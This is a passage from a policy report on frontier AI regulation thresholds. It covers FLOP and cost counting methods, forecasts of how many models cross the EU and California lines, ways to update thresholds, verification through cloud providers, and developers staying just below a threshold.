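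Inference budgets can vary very widely. Ord notes that OpenAI showed o3 using 10,000 times more compute than the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. He recommends tests that assume a substantial inference budget, and the EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

A threshold based on test results should therefore set a spending limit per task. For example, a model might qualify if it completes half of the tasks at no more than $1,000 each. Dollars are a better unit than tokens because the limit should reflect what an attacker can afford, and the price per token varies between models. The rule also has to specify which tools the model gets. A regulator worried about criminals might choose a limit of a few thousand dollars per task, while one worried about foreign governments would have to set it much higher.

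*The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. If that continues, a task that costs $10,000 today will cost $1,000 to $2,000 in a year. Testers who want to know what ordinary criminals will be able to do next year should therefore test at several times the budget criminals have now.

This gets expensive, since one attempt at each of 200 tasks costs $2 million at $10,000 per attempt. Testers can save money by running every task at several low budgets and only a sample at the highest. If scores stop rising well before the highest budget, spending more would probably not reveal much. If they are still rising there, they are only a lower limit on what the model can do.

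## How many models does each line catch, and can the line be moved in time?

When the EU and US governments chose their FLOP thresholds, only a few models were above 10^25 and none was known to be above 10^26. More models now exceed both, but there is no official count. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk (text on the law firm Hannes Snellman's website), but no list seems to have appeared as of December 2026. The AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The Commission has not named them all, and some may have only ordinary general-purpose models.

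### What the public data show

The best substitute is Epoch AI's list of 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, plus 22 that probably took less but may have reached that level. Twelve developers made the 33 models, including Huawei and the oil company Saudi Aramco. The entries stop in mid-2025, and only Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch AI calls speculative) have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's September 2026 summary adds Grok 4, the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

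These figures are quite uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and eight models have no figure. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often estimates training compute from benchmark scores. In a check on models with known totals, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, although the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

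It is even harder to count the companies that meet both of California's conditions, a model above 10^26 FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million. Public estimates put only two developers above the FLOP threshold, Anthropic and the maker of Grok, now called SpaceXAI. But Epoch AI also tracks the computing power of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as leading developers, and all five either earn far more than $500 million or belong to companies that do. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be a modest expense for any of them. So the true number is probably at least five, and large Chinese companies such as ByteDance could add to it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still faces as it implements SB 53.

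### Two forecasts

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They project the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assume that 40% of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90% of the total. They run the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions to get a range.

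Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later, instead starts by projecting investment in the largest training run, what that investment buys and how long the run lasts. It then estimates how many other models will be nearly as large. The table gives the median forecasts, with Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
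|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | Not stated |
| 2029 | Not forecast | Not forecast | Over 200 |

The forecasts agree fairly well until the end of 2026 and then diverge. Epoch AI's forecast of the number of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 ranges from about 60 if investment levels off to more than 500 if it booms and spreads across many developers.

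Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes a model only if it is, for example, highly cited, expensive to train or widely used. Large models nearly always qualify, but smaller ones often don't. Of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, fewer than half counted as notable. The forecasts are therefore probably too low, and the error should grow as the frontier moves further above a fixed threshold. By 2028, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP may be too ordinary for the database but would still be subject to the EU's rules.

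Epoch AI's figures may also include models that the AI Act does not cover and miss some that it does. Some models above 10^25 FLOP are available only in China, and three of the 33 on Epoch AI's list generate video, so those three may not be general-purpose models under the Act. But Epoch AI's forecast does not count post-trained versions separately, so it would leave out Cursor's Composer 2.5, even though Cursor's own training accounts for most of that model's total compute.

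### Have the forecasts held up?

Early counts fit Kumar and Manning's forecast for the EU threshold. Their method gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. By mid-2025 Epoch AI's list had reached 33, already within the range Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of that year.

The public record is well behind the forecasts for the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Three models are estimated to exceed it, which equals the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025 and is far below the 24 to 30 expected by the end of 2026. The largest known training run has also barely grown. Epoch AI's forecast assumed growth of 4.6-fold a year, which would have taken the largest run from Grok 3's total in February 2025 to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, but the largest known run by then was a tenth of that size.

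The gap has two possible explanations, with opposite implications for a regulator. Developers may have put their computation into post-training and inference instead of larger pre-training runs, so fewer models have crossed the threshold than expected. Or they may have trained the larger models but published too little for anyone to estimate the totals. The second probably accounts for much of the gap, because the public list has no numerical estimate even for o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Confirming this would require figures from the developers.

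The number of covered models matters because someone has to examine them. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If all 77 models in the median forecast for the end of 2026 were on the EU market, each staff member would have about two to examine. On the same assumption, each would have between four and five by the end of 2028.

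Raising the threshold would reduce the number of covered models only temporarily. On the median forecast, moving it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 would cut the number from 77 to 24, but two years later it would be back up to 81.

The number of companies should grow more slowly than the number of models, since one company can release several large models a year. Neither forecast covers companies, so there is no comparable projection for California's revenue condition.

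### A threshold that follows the largest run

Lawmakers could avoid repeated amendments by defining the threshold relative to the frontier. For example, a law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, so a regulator could plan its staffing.

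That steady number follows almost directly from their assumptions. Suppose developers use T FLOP in a year to train all their models, and the largest run takes a share s of that. If models within a factor of ten of the largest take 90% of the total, and on average are c times the size of the largest, then

number of models covered = 0.9 × T ÷ (c × s × T) = 0.9 ÷ (c × s)

T cancels, so the number of covered models doesn't depend on how fast training compute grows. The middle of the range that Kumar and Manning assume for s is about 0.16. Using that value and a reasonable value of 0.4 for c gives 14 models.

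The number of models caught depends on how concentrated the industry is. The formula would give 45 models if the largest run took 5% of all training compute, and four or five if it took half. The actual counts were 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Kumar and Manning's medians for later years are 14 to 16, but their 90% intervals run from 6 to 35, so 14 to 16 is far too narrow a range to use as a prediction.

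Grok 4's training run is the largest known, so the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, between the EU's and California's. Of the models on Epoch AI's 2025 list, Grok 3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth have estimates above that. The estimates for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Claude Sonnet 4 are exactly 5 × 10^25, and those for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B are below it.

A developer would find it hard to know in advance whether such a law will cover its next model, because that depends on what its competitors do. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the reference model for three months at a time. But Epoch AI assumes that the largest training runs take about 100 days, so the threshold could change before a run finishes. A company might pay for strict security during training and then find that a rival's larger model had made its own model exempt. Applying the threshold in force on the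 day training starts would solve this for a run already under way, but not for a company ordering chips a year ahead.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because if the largest run is secret, the regulator will set the threshold too low and cover models well behind the frontier. It could require companies to report their totals, but publishing the resulting threshold would reveal the size of the largest run, which is ten times the threshold. Companies may also resist reporting. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in March that larger providers had been hesitant to share information with the AI Office, including a summary of training data that the law requires. Huxiu also points to a gap in the AI Act, whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company might argue that the duties didn't apply to its largest model because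 it was still in that stage.

The most serious fault of a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run is that models can fall below it without becoming any safer. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a run that matches today's record will be a tenth of the record in about 17 months. A company that trains a new model with the same compute after that will have no duties, even though the model will have almost five times the effective compute of the old one if algorithmic efficiency triples each year. A law could keep its duties in place for models it already covers, but new models trained with the same compute would still be exempt.

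One very large run could also exempt nearly every other company. If a company trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to a tenth of that, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about the training compute of Grok 4. A threshold based on rank is less sensitive to this. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, so one huge run takes only one of the ten places. But a regulator would need reliable totals for ten models instead of one, and a new model would still fall outside the law once ten others were larger.

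### Who can change the threshold

The alternative is to set a fixed threshold and give someone the power to change it. The main ways to do this differ in how quickly they work and what they can change.

| Route | Who decides | Likely time | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Three to six months after adoption, plus drafting | None |
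| California's annual review | State legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology | About a year | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| Rule under the FRONTIER Act | An under secretary of commerce | Several months to several years | None, since the bill is not law |
| Capability definition kept by CAISI | CAISI, if Congress directs it to | Not specified | Proposal only |

### The EU's unused power

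The Commission can use a delegated act to change certain details of an EU law without a new law. Article 51(3) (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu) requires it to amend the thresholds this way when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.

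The article doesn't make clear whether the threshold should fall as algorithms improve or rise with the largest training runs. Political pressure has mostly been to raise it. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

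The Commission accepted in principle the case for changing the threshold. In 2025 its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Out-Law, a legal news service, that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He said the threshold should change over time and that the Commission should supplement it with measures of capability.

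The Commission also had technical advice from its own research centre, the JRC, which worked with outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025 and published six reports, including one on training compute thresholds (JRC, 2025). More than a year later, the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The legal procedure can't explain the delay, since the Commission could have completed it several times. A more likely obstacle is that a higher threshold would exempt models that may be dangerous, while a lower one would add to the work of a small office and anger governments that want fewer rules.

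### California's annual review

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to assess each year whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. The department can recommend changes to the FLOP threshold, the revenue condition or the metric itself, but only the legislature can make them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

California bills usually pass by September and take effect the following January, so a change recommended at the start of 2027 would normally apply from 2028. An urgency bill can take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds majority. Over the year that an ordinary bill takes, at the rates used above, the largest training runs could grow fivefold and the compute needed for a given capability could fall to a third.

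California's legislature can at least consider every option at once. For example, it could lower the FLOP threshold and raise the revenue condition in the same bill. However, New York and Illinois have written the 10^26 figure into their statutes. If California changes its definition and they don't, developers will lose the advantage of a common threshold.

### Rulemaking under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill starts from 10^26 operations and lets officials adjust the thresholds by rule. An under secretary of commerce responsible for AI security would write the rules. If both houses do not pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce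 it.

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, take public comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and wait another 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. This takes several months to several years, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, and a White House review of economically important rules typically adds several months. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs would become 25 times as large during a two-year rulemaking.

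An agency may speed up the process by skipping some or all of these steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced chips to China. Congress could also set a deadline or shorten the comment period in the FRONTIER Act. But in the closest precedent, the Commerce Department never finished its first rule under Biden's order.

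Courts may also limit what an agency can change. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. A clear power to adjust the FLOP threshold should survive a challenge, but it might not allow the agency to switch to a different metric, such as test results.

Raising the threshold kept the old export controls on supercomputers working only until processing speed itself became an obsolete measure. For several years after that, the controls were ineffective at best. An agency that can change the number but not the metric may have the same problem if training compute stops being a useful measure.

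### A capability definition kept up to date

A 2026 proposal from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, would give officials this wider power. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado argues that the existing FLOP thresholds have no strong technical basis. She wants Congress to direct CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to write a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. CAISI would consult the private sector and update the definition regularly.

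This would deal with two problems that a new FLOP figure can't fix. A small model distilled from a dangerous one would be covered if it kept the dangerous ability, and a large but harmless model would be exempt. A single federal definition might also keep state laws from diverging, if Congress required states to use it or they chose to.

The proposal doesn't specify a test, a score or a schedule for CAISI to revise them. CAISI doesn't regulate companies, so Congress would have to give CAISI's definition legal force or have another part of the Commerce Department adopt each version as a rule. If each version needed a rule, updates could be as slow as under the FRONTIER Act. Consulting industry is useful because developers know their models best, but they also have an interest in where the threshold falls.

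Maldonado also wants the category to stay focused on a relatively small number of models while identifying both today's technological frontier and the greatest risks, and these aims are in tension. For a while, the frontier models may also be the riskiest. But once several developers can reproduce a dangerous ability in their own models, a definition based on that ability has to cover all of those models. CAISI could keep the number small only by raising the required level of ability each year, and the models that no longer qualified would be as dangerous as when it first covered them.

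## Which metric can be measured, checked and least easily avoided?

Whatever threshold a legislature chooses, a regulator has to identify the models above it, and at present it relies mostly on what developers report. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU, US and UK approaches and found no independent technical means of confirming a reported compute total or detecting an undeclared training run. There is also no agreed standard for measuring training compute, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, so two honest companies can arrive at different totals for the same model.

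### Two ways to count FLOP

According to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Commission lets providers estimate training compute from the model's design (6 × parameters × training tokens) or from the hardware they used, but they must document how they made the estimate.

*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail for both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier work it cites found a gap of at most about a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some inputs.

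The design method needs the parameter count and dataset size, which many companies keep secret. It leaves out the computation for long texts, but this rarely changes the estimate much. For Llama 3.1 405B, its formula gives a figure only about 6% below a detailed count.

The weakest input to the hardware method is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, and a company that assumes 60% when the true figure is 30% doubles its compute estimate. Chips failed about every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3, but the failures lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1%. The method also counts all work done on the developer's chips, including work that the law excludes, and misses work done on another company's chips.

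In their report for the Commission's research centre, Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and use their geometric mean (the square root of their product). Their annex instead recommends the harmonic mean, which is lower whenever the estimates differ. If the two estimates were 8.3 × 10^25 and 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP, the geometric mean would be just above 10^26 and the harmonic mean just below it.

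### One model on both sides of 10^26

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, published in 2024 by an industry body whose members include leading developers, accepts a cruder hardware method with no adjustment for utilisation. Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 20,000 H100 chips for 65 days at 40% of peak speed. The two calculations are:

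from the design: 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

from the hardware at peak speed: 20,000 × 65 × 86,400 × 10^15 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The Forum calls both methods valid, but only the hardware method puts the model above California's threshold. A court would probably prefer the lower figure, since a chip performs no operations while it waits for data. The Forum considers the design method more precise and suggests the hardware method for initial assessments. The hardware method suits that purpose because a developer whose total is below the threshold, even assuming its chips run at peak speed, needs no further calculation.

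A second example is harder to resolve because the disagreement is about principle. Suppose a company trains twelve models with 10^25 FLOP each, joins them into a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its parts for each token) and briefly trains the result. Under the Forum's rule, the parts become a single model and all the computation counts, so the total is at least 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the twelve, about 10^25 FLOP, because they think the combined model mostly draws on abilities the parts already had. They accept that their rule could hide computation and would reconsider it if developers exploited it.

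### What belongs in the total

Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, but developers also do other computation. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimates that developing a model, including experiments and failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. By that estimate, if the final run took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the whole project took between 7.2 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

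The table compares the two sets of proposed counting rules.

| Question | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs and experiments | Leave out | Leave out |
| Separate models joined and trained further | Count everything | Depends on how the developer joins them |
| Another company's base model | No specific rule | Add its compute to the later training |
| Teacher models | No specific rule | Count the outputs made for the student, but not the teacher's own training |
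| Reusable synthetic data | No specific rule | Leave out |
| Small items | Ignore if they change the total by less than 5% | No detailed tracking if they add up to less than 20% |
| Several versions of one model | Report only the best in each period, such as six months | No specific rule |

Leaving out failed runs makes sense if the law is about dangerous models, because a finished model is equally capable whether its developer needed one attempt or five. It makes less sense if the law aims to identify developers with large budgets, since the failures also cost money.

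For unclear cases, Erben and colleagues propose counting computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating a dataset with another model meets neither condition, because any developer could reuse the dataset. The Commission nevertheless counts the computation used to generate most synthetic data, and the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the methods that improve a model.

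Reward models show the limits of this approach. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that developers may generate millions of responses to build a reward model, and that its quality strongly affects what the main model learns. But one reward model can help train several main models, and nobody has a good way to divide its compute among them. Leaving that compute out is practical, but the total then tracks capability less closely.

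Splitting training between companies raises a different problem. If one company uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP to train a base model and another adds 4 × 10^25, the final model took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, although neither company used 10^26. The second company may not know how much the first used, and the first has no control over what the second does. The total is the better guide to capability, but the law also has to state which company must report it and require the first to disclose its share.

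Rules that let developers leave out small items can also decide whether the law covers a model. Under Erben and colleagues' rule, a developer that used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could leave out 19% and report 9.7 × 10^25, unless the regulator asked for the rest. They defend the 20% limit on the grounds that it is roughly the size of the measurement error. That is reasonable for a filter but generous for a rule that decides who can be fined.

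The Forum's rule on versions saves a lot of repeated testing. But the developer chooses what "best" means, and the version with the highest general score may not be the one that can give the most information about pathogens.

### What a training run costs

Training GPT-4 cost $40 million or $800 million, depending on the accounting method. The higher figure is Cottier and colleagues' estimate of the cost of buying the hardware. The lower one covers electricity and only the value the hardware lost during the final run, because its owner can use it again. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are on average about twice those based on lost value, which would put GPT-4 at roughly $80 million.

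A company that owns its chips could report either its own cost or the market price. Its own cost depends on the age of the chips. Suppose a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and networking. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year, so by their formula an hour of use costs $1.47 on a new chip and $1.07 on a year-old one. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 69 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. Before electricity, training the same model would cost $102 million on new chips and $74 million on year-old ones.

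Cloud credits cause a similar problem. If a cloud company invests in a startup by giving it $120 million of free computing time, the startup may pay almost nothing for its training run. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act avoided this by using market prices, so the startup's run would count the same as a paying customer's. But regulators then have to choose which market price to use, and the H100 prices reported in October 2026 differed by a factor of 2.5.

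Counting staff costs can also move a project across a $100 million threshold. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, research staff made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost. If hardware and energy cost $60 million, the full cost would therefore be $85 million to $118 million. Excluding employees' equity, staff made up 19% to 33%, and the total would be $74 million to $90 million. A regulator would also have to decide how much of each person's time went to the project. Cottier and colleagues had to assume anything from 5% to 80% for most contributors.

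Data costs are no easier to include. A company that licenses an archive pays a fee, while a publisher that trains on its own archive pays none, even if their models are identical.

For a threshold, the market price of computation alone is probably the best of these options. Its one advantage over a FLOP count is that multiplying chip-hours by a price requires no estimate of utilisation. But it reveals little about what the developer can afford, which was the main reason for a cost test. Erben and colleagues consider cost thresholds feasible but harder to apply than compute thresholds, "with little upside".

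### Who can check the figure

| Metric | Who holds the evidence | When it is available | Incentive near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP from the design | Developer | Before training, if the plan holds | Train slightly less, or rely more on work that does not count |
| FLOP from the hardware | Developer and cloud provider | Estimate before training, better figure afterwards | The same |
| Cost at market prices | Developer and cloud provider, plus published prices | Estimate when training starts | Use fewer chip-hours, or train when prices are low |
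| Developer's own cost | Developer and its auditors | After training | Assign spending to other projects |
| Test score | Whoever ran the test | After at least some training | Test less thoroughly, or weaken the tested skill |

Cloud providers are the most useful outside source for checking how much compute a developer has used. They already record chip-hours for billing, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes using these records to work out each customer's total operations. Providers would also verify the identity of customers who use a lot of compute, much as banks verify theirs, and report high-risk customers to the government.

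These records have gaps. A company that trains on its own chips has no independent provider, and when a customer uses several providers, each provider's records cover only part of the total. The EU also faces a jurisdiction problem, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud providers for the records as proof of compliance.

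A bill also doesn't show what the chips were doing. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Meters built into the chips might eventually give better evidence. H100s already have counters for operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and anyone with access to the chip's firmware can reach them. Tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread.

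Until then, regulators can compare the developer's two estimates with each other and with the energy used in training. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This test could catch a very large understatement, but it would miss a developer that reports 9 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure is 1.2 × 10^26.

Regulators could also investigate any model whose benchmark scores are unusually high for its reported total. Such scores would help them decide whom to question but would be weak proof of a false report, because estimates based on scores are imprecise and a developer with unusually good methods would look as suspicious as one that had lied. Employees know much more than outsiders can infer, so protecting whistleblowers may deter false reports more than any of these calculations.

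Transformer argues that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is very unlikely to train it in secret and lie to the government. That is plausible for an entire training run, because many employees and suppliers would know about it. But a company near the threshold may not need to lie, because it can choose the lower of two accepted counts.

Anyone checking a test score also has to confirm that the model tested is the version the company released. The score comes much later than a FLOP estimate. In Erben and colleagues' timeline, a developer has a rough parameter count one to three months before training and a reliable compute estimate in the two weeks before it starts, and training then takes two to six months.

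### Staying just below the threshold

Heim and Koessler are right that cutting training compute also weakens the model if the design and training method stay the same. The effect depends on the size of the cut. With the scaling exponent of 0.05 used earlier, a developer that planned to use 10^27 FLOP and stopped just below 10^26 would raise the model's loss by about 12%. One that planned to use 1.2 × 10^26 and stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 would raise it by only about 1%, which few customers would notice.

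The 10^26 FLOP threshold is hard to avoid for the leading developers, whose largest runs are several times above it, but easy to avoid for developers whose runs would fall near it. How many of them do so will depend on the duties it triggers. A developer is unlikely to weaken its product to avoid publishing a short report, but might do so to avoid a mandatory outside audit.

A developer that stays below a training-compute threshold can make up for the lost training with a better algorithm, a teacher model whose own training doesn't count toward the threshold, or more computation when the model answers. Heim and Koessler regard better algorithms as natural progress, not avoidance. But a threshold gives developers an extra reason to look for such methods. Erben and colleagues warn that a threshold might steer research away from techniques that use a lot of computation now but could prove valuable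 later.

If safety training doesn't count toward the threshold, developers have a reason to label other training as safety work, and the two are often hard to tell apart. Erben and colleagues would count it for that reason, but doing so gives a developer just below the threshold a reason to do less safety training. The law could reduce this harm by letting a developer apply for an exemption when safety training alone would take a model over the threshold, though someone would have to examine each application.

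A simpler precaution is to ask developers for the calculation before they reach the threshold. Since the two counting methods seldom differ by more than a factor of two, a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could require any developer whose own estimate is above 5 × 10^25 to file both counts and a list of what it left out. Cloud providers could help by issuing warnings when a customer's chip-hours reach set fractions of a threshold, which Ansari describes as part of Egan and Heim's scheme. Developers just below 10^26 would still escape the main duties, but the regulator would know who they were and could check their arithmetic.

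## What if training compute is no longer the scarce input?

A FLOP threshold is a good guide to capability only while developers need more training compute to get a better model. They also need electricity, data, money and research ideas, and a shortage of any of these can slow them down. An input binds if more of it would speed up progress while more of the others would not.

Suppose a company has enough chips for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP and enough money for 5 × 10^27, but its data centre has power for only 10^27. Power is the limit, so buying more chips would not allow a larger run. If the company quadruples its power supply, it can train with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and chips become the limit. In practice, better data or a better algorithm can partly make up for missing chips.

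### Which input binds in 2026

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues asked whether the training compute of the largest models could keep growing about fourfold a year. They examined power, chip production, data and the "latency wall", a limit on training speed caused by unavoidable delays within a run. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 400 times the largest known run today, would probably be feasible by 2030. According to The Decoder, power and chips were the biggest obstacles, and a run at a single site in 2030 would have 1 to 5 gigawatts available.

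Power for data centres was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but chip production became the tightest one in 2026, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). Within chip production, the bottleneck moved from packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, to the memory itself in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and advanced processors to become a more serious bottleneck too. New chip factories take two to four years to build. Martin (2026) reports in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* that Nvidia has indicated supply could fall roughly $100 billion short of demand next year.

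Companies also differ in what constrains them. In late 2025 Microsoft still named energy as its main concern, while OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that their constraint had shifted from power to chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt US data centre a year late costs its owner more than $500 million over the centre's lifetime. *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) says that by October research firms were warning about power, slow construction, immature technology and funding as well as chips. The reports of unsold Nvidia servers, however, are evidence against a chip shortage.

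A shortage of some kind of hardware probably limits the leading developers. But which hardware is scarce has changed about once a year, faster than most legislatures could amend a threshold.

### When chips or power run short

Scarcity has slowed the growth of computing power but hasn't stopped it. The combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The leading developers can increase their compute faster than that for a while by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If they started with 25% and their compute grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it in about three years.

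Training also competes with serving customers for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them only 3.4-fold, although the demand figure is highly uncertain. A company that is short of chips can limit its customers' use, raise prices, cut research or train smaller models.

A rough calculation suggests that this competition matters more than the number of chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Half of them, running at 40% of peak speed, could complete 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, six times the compute of the largest known training run. Either OpenAI found better uses for its chips or it trained a larger model without disclosing how much compute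 it used.

If the largest runs stop growing, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers more and more of the companies behind the leaders. A run of that size needs only about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, so a company can do one even when nobody can get enough chips for 10^28. The leaders may still be well ahead in capability, but training FLOP no longer reflects their lead, because their models can improve through better algorithms or by working longer on each task. *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

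If a shortage raised the price of compute, a law that used only a cost threshold would start to cover smaller training runs, even though those runs were no more dangerous than before. At $1.44 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 10^26 FLOP, but at October's H100 transaction price of $2.74 it buys only 5.3 × 10^25, about half as much.

The plateau could also end suddenly. Epoch AI notes that companies kept building data centres while the growth of training runs slowed, so they have more compute in reserve for a very large run. A legislature that had dropped its FLOP threshold during the plateau would have no early warning of that run.

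### When data runs short

By the 6-times formula, a developer that has run out of useful text can use more training compute only by adding parameters or repeating the text. It may do better to spend its money on other kinds of data, such as problems and solutions written by experts, text generated by a model, or training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and gets a score.

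A FLOP count barely reflects the work experts put into training data. Suppose a company pays specialists $100 an hour for 100,000 hours, and they write 500 tokens an hour. The company has spent $10 million on 50 million tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on them once takes 3 × 10^19 FLOP, which costs about $42 at $2 per chip-hour. Reinforcement learning on the experts' problems would take far more compute, since the model attempts each problem many times, but the FLOP count still wouldn't reflect the problems' quality.

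Generated environments are a less extreme case. The developers of Kimi K2 used models to produce whole environments, including tools, tasks and rules for scoring them. Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-writers point out that existing ways of counting FLOP don't capture this work neatly. The same is true when a developer uses models to judge and filter existing text.

The cost tests in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would also have left out the experts' pay, because they counted only the cost of computation. A test based on all research spending would include that pay if the law counted spending on data as research spending.

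It is hard to tell how close developers are to this situation, because training data has no market price comparable to chip rental rates. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists the most credible reasons for a break in AI's growth as investors or regulators losing their tolerance for growth, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research, but not a shortage of data. Data may still limit models in particular fields, such as laboratory biology, long before it limits general-purpose models.

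### When money runs short

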